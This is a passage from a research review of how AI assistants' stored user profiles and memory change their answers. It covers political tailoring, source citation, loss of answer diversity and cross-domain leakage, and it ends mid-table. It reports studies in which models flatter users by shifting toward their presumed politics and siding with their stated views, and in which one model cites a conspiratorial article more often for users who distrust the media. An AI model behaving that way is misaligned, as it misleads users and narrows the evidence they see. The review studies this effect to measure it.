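In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested the actual ChatGPT product. They gave one account conservative views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and another account liberal ones, without naming a party. Repeating statements of these views up to ten times stored nothing in ChatGPT's memory, but discussing abortion for eight messages produced a long entry on the user's support for abortion rights.

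The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. The words "economy" and "local" appeared more often in the conservative account's answers, and "democracy" and "global" in the liberal account's. Custom instructions had a similar effect to memory. This was a small qualitative study with invented users and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. But it suggests that opinions on one set of issues can affect answers about another, so a reference set limited to subjects the user has discussed could miss part of the change.

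### Separating who the user is from what the user thinks

A profile might record that a user is a conservative or that she opposes a particular regulation. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of identity and opinion separately on 13 models. They wrote 450 short news items with evidence for both sides. One reported that stricter air-quality rules had brought 22% more investment in renewable energy projects and 12% higher compliance costs for manufacturers. Each model commented on items presented alone or with a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, or both. Three judge models, two of which were also among the 13 tested, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

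All 13 models moved towards the presumed position of the user's group even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also moved towards a stated opinion, but models that were more sensitive to the group were usually less sensitive to stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76). Changing the group from left to right moved Kimi K2.5's score by up to 15.8 points, but the model moved away from stated opinions, with a 5.2-point gap between its scores for left-wing and right-wing opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's score moved by 4.6 points for groups and 10.3 for opinions. An audit of stated opinions alone would have wrongly found that Kimi does not shift towards its users' politics.

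The study also measured lost viewpoints fairly directly, by having the judges flag comments that presented one side's facts or arguments but omitted the other's. They flagged 9% of comments with no user information, 20% with the group description, 28% with the opinion and 39% with both.

These rates probably overstate the effect of a stored profile in normal use. The prompt asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with the given background, which encourages tailoring. The judges were also imperfect. Their average scores correlated with human scores at 0.63 on 100 comments that had both kinds of information.

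Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared how political ideology, race, gender, age and education affected models' answers by varying them in invented biographies. The models used a five-point scale to answer questions adapted from national election surveys. Answers differed between liberal and conservative biographies by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The other four characteristics had small and inconsistent effects.

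A user's job could still hint at the politics that Claude leaves out of a profile by default. Hagar tested two occupations that each lean strongly toward one party in the United States, college professor and real estate broker, and neither significantly changed the political balance of the sources that models cited. Leaving politics out of a profile therefore probably removes much of the effect, but it may not remove all of it, because a long profile contains many clues and the models in the student experiment often guessed a person's politics from everyday conversation.

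A user's political profile can also affect how readily a model accepts their arguments. Elbouanani and colleagues ran about 150,000 simulated conversations in which users with different politics defended the same position. For example, a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax rise, the first because it burdens workers and the second because it extends the state. The four open-weight models they tested accepted the left-leaning users' arguments more readily. With such a model, a right-leaning user would meet more disagreement, and so perhaps more opposing views, than a left-leaning user with the same opinion. Further training on different political texts could largely erase or reverse this pattern, so it isn't inherent to language models.

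### Stored preferences and the sources an assistant cites

In April 2026, CJR reported that no study had directly tested how personalization affects the news sources a chatbot presents. Hagar tested this in early October with six current models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The models answered five questions about the American midterm elections, such as whether fraud was likely to play a role and which party would win the Senate.

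For each question, every model received the same ten search results: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and one article with a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar varied only a memory of one or two sentences, inserted just before the question. One memory described the user as liking a particular outlet, and others described the user's party, occupation or distrust of the mainstream media. Hagar ran each combination of model, memory and question ten times, for 3,000 answers in total.

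Any extra text in a prompt might change an answer, so Hagar included a placebo memory: "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk." Averaged over the six models, the placebo had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table compares the other memories with no memory and with the placebo. Balance runs from −1 (all left-leaning sources) to +1 (all right-leaning).

| Memory | Outcome | Against no memory | Against the houseplant |
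|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning outlet | That outlet among the first three citations | +33.0 points | +35.7 points |
| Likes a centrist outlet | Same | +32.7 points | +35.0 points |
| Likes a right-leaning outlet | Same | +39.0 points | +36.7 points |
| Is a Republican | Balance of the first three citations | +0.125 | +0.110 |
| Is a Democrat | Same | −0.035 (not significant) | −0.052 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Same | +0.123 | +0.115 |
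| Distrusts mainstream media | False or conspiratorial article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | +6.3 points |

Outlet preferences have a large and well-supported effect. When memory held a preference for a right-leaning outlet, GPT-6 Astra cited that outlet among its first three sources 78% of the time, up from 24%. The OpenAI models cited about three sources per answer, so a preference often brought in an outlet they would otherwise have left out. The Claude models already cited six or seven of the ten outlets, so a preference mostly moved the outlet up the list. Claude users would therefore still see mostly the same outlets, but a user who reads only the first source or two could notice the change.

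The placebo results are less reassuring for individual models. With the houseplant in memory, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted 0.133 to the right, more than it did for a Republican user (0.073), and Claude Fable 5.1 cited the right-leaning outlet 20 points more often. With six models and five outcomes, one or two such results would be expected by chance. Fifty answers per model give noisy estimates, so the averages are more reliable than any one model's figure.

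The party results show that answers can follow a user's politics without becoming less balanced. Without memory, all six models leaned left in their first three citations, by 0.10 to 0.36, although the available sources were evenly split. With the Republican user's memory, GPT-6.1 Sol, the most left-leaning model, moved from −0.36 to about −0.12. If balance means equal space for each side, adapting to this user's party made his sources more balanced.

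With the distrust memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited it. A count of distinct sources or positions would record this increase as greater diversity, even though the facts are settled. Hagar also counted citations that criticized the article, so the percentages measure exposure to the claim, not support for it.

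An outlet is a rough proxy for a viewpoint, since two newspapers can report the same position and one newspaper can report several. To measure viewpoints, a researcher would have to extract the positions from the 3,000 answers and compare them with a reference set for each question. The search results were also fixed, so memory could not affect the answers by changing the wording of the search. Real profiles contain many facts besides a favourite outlet, which could weaken or strengthen its effect.

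## Dependence of answers on the stored profile

Hagar's one-line memories changed which sources the models cited, but they were invented, and each was tested at a single date. To find out how much a real profile affects a user's answers, and whether the effect is growing, an analyst can put the same probe questions to the assistant every few months, with the profile and without it. Profile dependence at time t is the average distance between the two sets of answers:

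D(t) = (1/Q) Σ d(A_q, B_q)

Here Q is the number of probe questions. A_q lists the share of each distinct answer to question q when the assistant uses the profile as it stood at time t, and B_q lists the shares when it answers without the profile. The distance d is the total variation distance, which was also used to compare Lena's exposure with a poll. Dependence ranges from 0, where deleting the profile would not change the shares, to 1, where the two sets of answers to each question have no answer in common.

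### Measuring dependence at one date

1. Save a copy of the profile, with the date and the model version.
2. Ask each question a fixed number of times with the profile, in chats that add nothing to it.
3. Ask it twice as many times without the profile, and divide these answers at random into two equal batches.
4. Mix all the answers together and group the equivalent ones, without looking at which condition each came from.
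5. Compute the distance between the answers with the profile and one of the batches without it.
6. Subtract the distance between the two batches without the profile, and average the results over all questions.

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance, which Jain and colleagues' comparison could not do.

Suppose the probe is "Suggest one hobby to take up this winter" and the assistant answers it ten times without a profile and ten times with each of two different profiles. The table shows the answers.

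| | Knitting | Chess | Choir | Climbing | Distance from no profile | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.97 bits |
| Profile A | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.16 bits |
| Profile B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.97 bits |

Profile A concentrates the answers on knitting and reduces the effective number of answers from 3.9 to 2.2. Profile B moves some answers from knitting and chess to choir and climbing but leaves their variety unchanged. Answers can therefore depend on the profile without narrowing, so a study needs the distance to measure dependence and the entropy to measure narrowing. Narrowing can also occur without dependence, as when a new model gave every user, including Lena, fewer positions on the congestion charge.

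The distances in the table do not account for chance variation between samples of ten answers. Two batches of ten drawn from the no-profile shares would differ by 0.30 on average, so a single distance of 0.20 would not be evidence of dependence. With 100 answers per batch, the average chance difference falls to about 0.10.

Subtracting the chance difference also overcorrects when the profile has a strong effect. If profile A's true distance were 0.40, ten answers per batch would give an average of 0.46 before the subtraction and 0.16 after it. Even with 100 answers per batch, the corrected figure would be about 0.30. The procedure is a cautious test of whether dependence exists, but it understates the size of the dependence by an amount that varies with the number of answers. An analyst should therefore use the same number of answers per batch at every date.

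The squared distance, Σ(a − b)², avoids this problem. It equals the chance that two answers generated with the profile are the same, plus the chance that two generated without it are the same, minus twice the chance that one generated with it and one generated without it are the same. An analyst can estimate each chance without bias by counting matching pairs, even in small samples. The squared distance is harder to interpret than the total variation distance but better for tracking change.

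### What counts as a different answer

In October, Lena's assistant described the same four positions as in January but ranked them by what each would cost a trader who drives. The measured dependence of its answers on her stored profile is zero if the analyst groups the answers by the positions they mention, but high if by what they recommend.

A profile can change the reasons for an answer while leaving the answer much the same. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect with 422 questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. Four models answered each question without memory and again after a short self-description giving a characteristic such as the user's age, occupation or disability. Another model assigned each step of the reasoning to one of 11 categories of values, such as preventing harm, and the researchers measured how much the sequence of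 categories differed from the one without memory.

The method was checked with text that should have no effect and text that should have a large one. Filler words and extra spaces produced no significant change beyond ordinary variation. Disclosures of events such as a bereavement or a serious illness raised one of the two distance measures by 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for the much smaller Qwen3-4B.

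All ten kinds of personal characteristic shifted the reasoning of all four models, by roughly 0.35 to 1 standard deviation of the ordinary variation. The final answers often remained plausible, so comparing only the recommendations could miss much of this dependence. However, the self-description came directly before the question, and a model might reasonably treat a disability mentioned there as something its advice should take into account. The same fact in a long profile could have less effect.

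For a real user, it makes sense to include both questions where the profile is relevant and questions where it is not, and to report the results separately. A user with a nut allergy wants answers about dinner to depend heavily on her profile, but the same dependence in answers about how vaccines work would be a reason for concern.

### Why dependence might change

Answers can come to depend more on the stored profile because the profile contains more, because the software retrieves it more often, or because a new model makes more use of it. An analyst can isolate one of these causes by changing it and holding the other two fixed.

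Suppose the dependence of the assistant's answers on Lena's profile rises from 0.05 in January to 0.30 in October. The analyst saved her profile on both dates and still has access to the model used on each. The analyst tests each profile with each model, which gives four results, and inserts the whole profile into the prompt every time to hold retrieval fixed.

| | January profile | October profile |
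|---|---|---|
| January model | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| October model | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The fuller profile adds 0.10 with the old model, and the new model adds 0.07 with the old profile. Together these changes account for 0.17 of the 0.25 rise. The other 0.08 appears only when both change, because the new model responds more strongly to the extra information. Each model needs its own baseline without a profile, since a new model may answer differently even without one.

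*COUNTERMEM* (2026), a study of software agents that store corrections to their own mistakes, provides a precedent for testing saved profiles. It saved copies of the memory after 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tasks and tested each with the same program for selecting memories. The tests did not add to the copies, so only the contents of memory differed between tests.

A profile's effect on answers can also change without the profile growing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates, but does not measure, how repeated summarization can intensify a preference, as each summary drops some detail and restates the rest more strongly. Comparing saved copies of a profile would show whether this had happened.

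For a single question, dependence is the retrieval rate multiplied by how much the profile shifts the answers when it is retrieved. If the shift is 0.30 and the software retrieves the profile one time in five, dependence is 0.06. If a software update triples the retrieval rate, dependence rises to 0.18 even though the profile and the model have not changed. The analyst can detect this by running the old and new retrieval software with the same profile and model.

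Outside researchers can run only part of this comparison. They can save the profile that a product displays and insert it into a prompt through the company's API, but the displayed profile may be incomplete, and companies retire old models. Researchers also can't run old versions of the product's retrieval software. The companies could run the full comparison if they kept the old models and retrieval software.

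Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a structured profile of the user, passages retrieved from past conversations, both, or neither. For each advice question, they first collected about 20 possible answers and identified those that would be useful to a given invented user. Averaged over the models, responses included 81% of the useful answers with no information about the user, 55% with retrieved passages, 43% with the profile and 40% with both.

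The profile had the larger effect, and adding retrieved passages to it made little further difference. The design may favour this result, because a program decided whether to retrieve passages for each question. The size of the effects is also uncertain. A regression on 800 scores from the same study estimates them at only 5.5 percentage points for the profile and 2.5 for the passages, which is hard to reconcile with the averages.

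### Swapping in another user's profile

A difference between answers with and without a profile does not show that the assistant is responding to this particular user. Any profile might make the assistant briefer, more practical or more inclined to agree. Hagar's houseplant memory was a check on the effect of irrelevant text, but a sentence about a houseplant is very different from a page about someone's life.

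Another user's profile is a more demanding control. Suppose Lena's profile and a stranger's each move the answers 0.30 from the baseline. If the distance between the two sets of answers is close to zero, both profiles have the same general effect. If it is close to 0.60, the answers have moved in different directions, and their content depends on whose profile the assistant has.

The analyst can also change one fact in the profile. Wang and colleagues reversed the stated preference in their invented profiles for questions on which models had tended to side with the user, and 94.8% of the responses switched sides too. A test across 20 different sets of user information classed 57.8% of one-sided responses as a general tendency and only 5.5% as specific to one profile, which suggests that siding with the user is fairly general. The two results are consistent if models tend to side with whoever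 is asking and the profile determines which side that is.

### MemBubble

Wang and colleagues filled the assistant's memory with conversations written specifically for the test. *MemBubble*, from October 2026, takes preferences from real conversations and passes them through functioning memory software. It groups equivalent answers into classes and measures answer-class entropy, which is the entropy of the share of answers in each class. Two answers are equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other.

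The benchmark has 1,000 cases in 35 languages, drawn from WildChat and a similar public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M. To build each case, a language model extracted a lasting preference from a conversation, and other models checked it. Another model, which was not given the preference, then wrote a request for one item of the same kind in a different situation. To make a history, the researchers hid the original conversation among an average of about 37 others in the same language.

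In one case, a French speaker had asked for help writing about the jazz guitarist Pat Metheny, whom she called a genius. The test question asked for one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the cellist Yo-Yo Ma seven times out of ten and three other musicians once each, an entropy of 1.36 bits. With four of the five memory mechanisms, it chose Metheny all ten times. With the fifth, MemoryOS, it chose him nine times, and seven of those answers had him representing France, although he is American.

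The total variation distance here is 1, because no musician appears in the answers both with and without memory. When the model received the whole history instead, its ten answers named four musicians, 6, 2, 1 and 1 times respectively, and none was Metheny. These answers were slightly more varied than those without memory.

#### Results by mechanism and model

Six models answered each question ten times under seven conditions. The table gives the average change in entropy compared with no memory.

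| Condition | What the model receives besides the question | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every conversation | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | Ten items from a layered store of recent dialogue, older topics and personal facts | −21.8% |
| NaiveRAG | The five conversations most similar to the question, in full | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | Three dialogue turns or summaries | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | Five notes with added descriptions and links | −39.9% |
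| mem0 | Ten short facts extracted from conversations | −46.7% |

The five memory mechanisms reduced the entropy of answers by 34.1% on average and the number of different answers by 25.0%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of questions that got the same answer all ten times rose from about 6% without memory to about 34% with it. Where diversity fell more, more answers also named the user's preference, so the loss of diversity was at least partly related to that preference.

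GPT-6 Sol lost the largest share of its entropy, about 43% averaged over the five mechanisms. With mem0, its entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.67 bits, or from 2.8 to 1.6 effective answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost the smallest share, about 23%, but it started with only 0.76 bits. All the models worked from the same stored memories, so these differences come from the models. A measure of dependence could therefore change by this much when a company replaces its model.

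The full history changed entropy little on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Entropy rose by 19% for GLM-5.3-flash and fell by about a quarter for Claude Haiku 4.5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the full history reduced diversity about as much as NaiveRAG did and more than MemoryOS did. Processing a history into memories therefore does not always reduce diversity more than supplying all of it.

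These figures come from questions that favour a large effect, because answers to a typical question have less diversity to lose. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.6 Luna, without memory, gave varied answers to it in a trial of five. They drew new answers for the main test, so chance variation in the trial did not inflate the comparison. The grouping of answers seems fairly reliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judge model's agreement with two human annotators was 0.76 and 0.79, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.84.

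*MemBubble* measures the answers' loss of diversity, not their dependence on the stored profile. The judge grouped the answers separately for each condition, so the groups aren't matched across conditions. To measure distances between conditions, a researcher would have to regroup the answers from all conditions together.

#### Why extraction might concentrate answers

Memory extraction could narrow answers by turning a passing remark into a general statement about the user. For example, a request for help with a few lines about Pat Metheny becomes a record that the user considers him a genius who opened new musical horizons for her. A model may treat such a record as an instruction to please her. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) also found that two memory systems, Mem0 and MemU, wrote fewer and less informative entries as conversations became longer. If strong preferences survive this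 compression better than other details, they will make up a larger share of the profile.

However, *MemBubble*'s own tests suggest that selection matters at least as much as rewriting. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 3.56 different answers in ten without memory. That number fell by 1.27 when NaiveRAG supplied a single conversation in its original words, and by 1.13 when mem0 supplied a single extracted fact. A preference can therefore dominate the answers without any rewriting if retrieval leaves out everything else.

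The text that accompanies the preference also matters. With five conversations instead of one, NaiveRAG's loss fell from 1.27 to 0.85 answers, probably because the added conversations were mostly about other things. With ten facts instead of one, mem0's loss rose from 1.13 to 1.35, possibly because several of the facts came from the same conversation and repeated the same preference.

In another test, on 200 of the questions, the researchers varied the number of unrelated conversations in the history. With no unrelated conversations, the four mechanisms that build a separate store performed similarly, losing between 1.24 and 1.39 answers. With 100, MemoryOS lost 0.40, A-Mem 0.54, MemoryBank 0.67 and mem0 0.93. The mechanisms seem to differ mainly in how well they keep a preference prominent as other material accumulates, and mem0 does this best. Keeping a preference prominent helps an assistant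 remember a nut allergy, but it also makes suggestions less varied.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by inserting the same preference once as an original remark and once as an extracted fact, with the same amount of unrelated text around each. *MemBubble* leaves the mechanism to future work.

Users could not easily undo the effect. Telling the model to give novel answers did little, and raising the sampling temperature above its usual value, which makes word choices more random, brought limited gains. More reasoning tended to reduce diversity slightly. Asking the question in ten different wordings increased diversity both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained.

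The histories in *MemBubble* also differ from a real user's. Only one conversation in each contains the tested preference, and the rest come from other people. The five mechanisms are research and open-source systems, not the memory in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. No one responds to the answers, so the benchmark cannot show whether a user who keeps hearing about Pat Metheny asks about him more often. Testing this would require randomizing memory for real users. Whether the user would have found the omitted musicians useful is a separate question.

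### Leakage between domains

A profile can narrow musical suggestions to a user's favourite musician. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories also affect answers in areas where the memories are irrelevant, which they call cross-domain leakage. For each of 200 cases, they put between 4 and 16 invented memories into the prompt and asked a question from another area of life. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for inappropriate use of the memories, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure.

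The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. Models failed most often when memories of education and formative experiences were paired with questions about health, with a failure rate cautiously estimated at 61%. Models often connected two areas through a broad theme or a phrase shared by the memory and the question.

The 53% is a failure rate for cases, and a model failed a case if any one of three answers failed. The median for a single answer was 28%. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, then kept those that also caused failures in other models, so the 53% does not mean that half of ordinary answers contain irrelevant memories. The judge was also somewhat strict. In a sample of 52 answers, a human agreed with only 68% of the failures it reported.

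Pulipaka and colleagues also ran the swap on 50 cases, replacing the memories with those from other cases and leaving the questions unchanged. Across the models tested, leakage ranged from 4% to 59.5% before the swap and from 2% to 20% after it. They conclude that the content of the memories causes the failures. This is right for these pairs, but the search had matched each question to its memories, so almost any replacement would have caused fewer failures. The rates after the swap may better indicate what happens when a user asks an ordinary question unrelated to the stored profile.

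The swap had an even larger effect in 200 other cases designed to test whether memories make a model agree with the user when it should be objective. On a sample of these, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. In a separate test, answers written with no memories still failed about 30% of the time. The judge could see the user's beliefs even when the model could not, so it may have counted some coincidental agreement as a failure. A study of dependence can avoid this by hiding the profile from whoever groups the answers.

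The researchers included a memory only if its similarity to the question met a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0% to 60%, so that fewer memories were retrieved, reduced average leakage from 50% to zero but increased failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A fall in dependence after an update could therefore mean that the assistant has become better at ignoring irrelevant facts, or that it has almost stopped using the profile. Probe questions to which the profile is relevant would distinguish the two.

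### Dependence over time

None of these experiments follows one user's profile as it grows. The closest is *MemBubble*'s test with added conversations, where the effect of a single preference mostly weakened as the history became longer. Those conversations were unrelated to the preference and contained nothing to reinforce it. The effect might be different in a real history, because users often return to the same interests. For example, a wildlife photographer who receives suggestions about wildlife photography may tell the assistant more about the subject.

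Several studies repeat measurements as memory accumulates, but they measure what a system remembers rather than how much its answers depend on the stored profile. *MemTrace* (2026) tests whether a system still remembers the same fact after different numbers of sessions. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) simulates weeks to months of use and records the contents of memory before and after every session, then tests whether systems recall current facts and discard outdated ones. Better recall allows answers to depend more on the profile, but an assistant could remember everything about a user and still give her the same answers as everyone else.

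*MemEvoBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant's unsafe responses, once stored in memory, lead to more unsafe responses. In each of three rounds, the assistant faces a related decision, and its response goes into memory before the next round. The same design could show whether personalized answers make later answers more personalized, but it would need many more rounds and a parallel series without memory.

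*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) comes closest to measuring growing dependence. It used a language model to play users with assigned characteristics over repeated sessions. When the assistant consulted memory, its responses were better and others could infer more about the user, and the gap between using and not using memory widened with more sessions. The assistant carried earlier guesses about the user into later conversations, often as assumptions, and the simulated users confirmed them or did not challenge them, so some wrong guesses became entrenched.

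This shows that the effect of memory can grow with use, at least for simulated users and those two outcomes. It does not establish whether answers to a fixed question moved further from the answers given without memory, or became less varied. The saved memory states in *From Recall to Forgetting* would be a convenient starting point for testing both, since a researcher could put the same probe questions to each state while keeping the model and retrieval software unchanged.

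## Specialization and harmful narrowing

A narrower range of topics, viewpoints or suggestions can be good for the user. Specialization means concentrating use on a few topics in a way that serves the user's own purposes. In *MemBubble*, memory led a model to suggest only Pat Metheny, and the entropy of its answers fell by the same amount whether or not the user would have welcomed other musicians. To distinguish specialization from harmful narrowing, an analyst has to know what the user lost and whether it mattered.

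Waller and Anderson's *Generalists and Specialists* proposed a measure of how broadly people spread their activity across an online platform, using an embedding for each community. *Investigating the Relationship Between User Specialization and Toxicity on Reddit* (2024) explains that a specialist's communities form a tight cluster, while a generalist's lie far apart.

An analyst can apply the same idea to a chat history by averaging the embeddings of all the conversations and measuring how similar the conversations are, on average, to that mean. A score of 1 would mean that all the conversations were identical. With the similarities assumed earlier for Omar, the programmer who also bakes, the score rises from 0.71 to 0.83 over the year. He has become more specialized, even though he now discusses seven subjects instead of two.

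Specialists are more likely to write high-quality replies and to stay in the communities they contribute to, according to *computer science prof and undergrad duo explore social phenomena*, a University of Toronto article about the research. Generalists are more likely to stay on the platform as a whole, and they engage with a more diverse group of people. These correlations may not hold for chat histories, where there are no other members to meet. The score also doesn't show why someone concentrates on a subject, so a nurse who asks only about drug doses could get the same score as a man who asks only about his dismissal.

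### Four users and five criteria

Consider four invented users:

- A nurse now keeps her assistant for drug calculations and reads widely elsewhere.
- A new mother used to ask about films, cycling and history, and now asks almost only about feeding and sleep.
- A man who lost his job asks about his former manager so often that his other questions have almost disappeared.
- A recent convert to the paleo diet gets answers that favour it, and he is content with them.

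Topic entropy would be low for the nurse, the mother and the dismissed man. The convert may still ask about many subjects, but he receives few viewpoints on one of them. The table applies five possible criteria for harm.

| | Nurse | New mother | Dismissed man | Diet convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses useful options | No | Possibly | Probably | Possibly |
| Loses evidence against a belief | No | Probably not | Yes, if answers take his side | Yes |
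| Finds it hard to return | No | No, though it may take years | Probably | Unclear |
| Would object on reflection | No | Unlikely | Quite possibly | Unclear |
| Lacks other sources | No | Depends on friends and family | Depends on whom he talks to | Depends on what he reads |

The mother's case shows why an analyst should look for lost options in the answers as well as in the topics. She loses little when she stops asking about cycling if she has no time to cycle. But if she asks how to go back to work and the assistant, knowing that she has a baby, lists only part-time jobs, she loses options within a subject she still cares about. Her topic entropy would not change.

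Lost evidence matters most for the convert and the dismissed man. The assistant has heard only the man's account of his dismissal, and its memory may store that account as fact. This criterion matters little for the nurse's arithmetic or anyone's taste in music. It counts only evidence relevant to the question, so leaving out a discredited claim is not a loss.

The return rate measures whether users came back to dropped topics, but not how hard it would be to do so. The mother could leave her old interests for three years and then return to them easily. The man, though, might ask about evening classes and get an answer that mentions his dismissal, which starts him talking about it again. An analyst could test for this by asking the assistant about his dropped topics and counting how often the answers lead back to his manager. Simulations with artificial users can measure more directly how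 hard it is to escape a narrow set of topics.

Users can object to narrowing only if they know about it. A chart of his year's conversations might be enough for the man to decide that he has spent too much time on his manager. The convert would need to see the unfavourable studies that the answers left out, because a chart of topics would not show the narrowing.

A lack of other sources makes the other losses matter more, though it isn't a harm in itself. The nurse's history would be more worrying if she had no other source of news. Chat histories don't show what other sources a user has, so researchers have to ask. Other sources also compensate only for the subjects they cover, so the nurse's newspapers would not alert her to a mistake in a dose.

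A reasonable rule is to call narrowing harmful if the user loses useful options or relevant evidence and does not get them elsewhere. The harm is worse if the user has difficulty returning to them, because it lasts longer. If the user objects to the narrowing, the case for calling it harmful is stronger, but contentment is harder to interpret.

### How much the user's approval counts

One reason to defer to users is that they know their own lives better than a researcher does. An outsider might interpret the new mother's history as a loss of curiosity, while she would attribute the change to a baby who doesn't sleep. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that adapting to people respects their autonomy to define their own preferences and values. On this view, even an assistant without a profile imposes the majority's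 norms on everyone else, because developers train models on averaged preferences.

Many tools are also meant to be focused. A calculator doesn't harm its users by doing only arithmetic, and a nurse who looks up a dose during a shift needs only the dose. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, similarly argues that selecting sources isn't bad in itself, because the world has too many supposed sources of information and many of them are terrible.

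The main objection is that users' preferences cannot be evidence that a system is good for them if the system shaped those preferences. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has come to want only what is available. In the standard example, which gave Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* its title, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. His contentment without the grapes is not evidence that he is better off without them.

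Gârbacea describes two ways an assistant could produce such preferences. In preference laundering, a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes. In value lock-in, which requires no bad intent, a system satisfies current preferences so well that users never meet the friction or new ideas that would have changed those preferences. The convert may approve of his answers partly because months of similar answers have taught him to, so his approval is not independent evidence that they are good. Gârbacea argues that both processes could happen but does not measure how often they do.

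If an assistant's influence were enough to discredit a preference, every preference would be suspect, since parents, teachers and books also shape what people want. Someone who discovers the cello through an assistant and comes to love it has learned something about herself. A more useful test is whether she keeps the preference after encountering the alternatives. Elster similarly distinguished adaptation from learning. Adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the missing options become available, while preferences based on experience of the alternatives tend to last.

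Researchers could test the convert's preference for the diet and the favourable answers by showing him the omitted studies, or switching off the assistant's memory of him for a month, and then asking him again. If he still prefers them, his choice deserves far more deference than before. If he changes his mind, his earlier contentment depended on what he had not seen. Asking him only whether he is satisfied would not distinguish these two cases.

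An assistant should not adapt everything to a user's preferences, even informed ones. Gârbacea would let assistants adapt tone, format and level of detail freely, but would require safeguards on value-laden topics and the same factual accuracy whatever the user prefers. An assistant following these rules could write warmly about the convert's recipes, but it would still report unfavourable trials when he asks whether the diet works.

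### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Nguyen distinguishes two structures that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, perhaps by accident. Someone whose friends are all well-informed professors of aesthetics might hear about every new opera and miss a political crisis, even though each friend is reliable. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders, so they dismiss opposing voices even when they hear them.

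Nguyen argues that exposure to missing views can burst a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. Lena was in something like a bubble when a new model gave her two positions on the congestion charge instead of four. Showing her the missing positions was a simple remedy because she had no reason to reject them. The convert would be closer to an echo chamber if his assistant told him that nutritionists who criticize the diet are all in the pay of food companies. New evidence from nutritionists might then confirm his suspicions.

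Strictly, an echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, so one person and an assistant do not make one. But an assistant's memory can store the distrust a user brings from such a community, and the assistant can repeat it. In a small example from Hagar's test, a one-line memory about distrusting the mainstream media changed which sources the models cited.

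Measures of viewpoint diversity detect bubbles much better than echo chambers. An answer that describes all four positions on the congestion charge but calls the supporters of three of them liars would still score full marks for coverage. Studies should therefore label separately whether an answer gives the user reasons to distrust the people who hold a position, as opposed to reasons to doubt the position itself. Some distrust is justified, so the label should also record whether the answer gives evidence for it.

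Bubbles can also make people too confident. Nguyen gives the example of someone who believes in the paleo diet and picks his trusted peers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should therefore add little to his confidence. A stored profile can have a similar effect. If an assistant's memory records that he favours the diet and the model tends to agree with its user, ten favourable answers give him little more evidence than one. He may not notice, because many users don't know that a system is filtering what they see, or how.

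### How PRISK separates tailoring from loss

PRISK is the test in which Wang and colleagues gave 13 models a profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. Its part on narrowing combines 50 invented or reconstructed users with 100 requests for advice, which gives 5,000 pairs. For each request, the researchers pooled the answers that models gave to all 50 users and merged duplicates into a list of possible options, V. A judge model then marked the options that would be useful to each user, A. If C is the set of options that a model actually gave, two measures follow:

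Coverage rate = |C| / |V|

Useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

The vertical bars mean the number of options in a set, and C ∩ A is the set of options that are both given and useful.

Suppose the new mother asks how to get some exercise, and eight of the 20 options on the list are practical with a baby. The table compares an answer that doesn't use her profile to two possible answers that do.

| Answer | Options given | Useful options given | Coverage rate | Useful-item recall |
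|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 10 | 6 | 50% | 75% |
| Profile, tailored | 6 | 6 | 30% | 75% |
| Profile, with loss | 6 | 3 | 30% | 38% |

Both answers that use the profile are shorter, and their coverage falls by the same amount. The tailored answer leaves out only suggestions she could not use, while the other also leaves out half of the useful ones. This difference shows up in recall of the useful suggestions but not in coverage or entropy.

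In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two users 12 options each for a request with 39 possible options, so coverage was 31% for both. One user received seven of the 16 options useful to them (44%), while the other received ten of 34 (29%).

#### Results

When the models received both the profile and the retrieved conversations, their average recall fell from 81% to 40%. Recall fell for all 13 models, by 28 to 52 percentage points. The table shows five of them.

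| Useful-item recall | Neither | Retrieved conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
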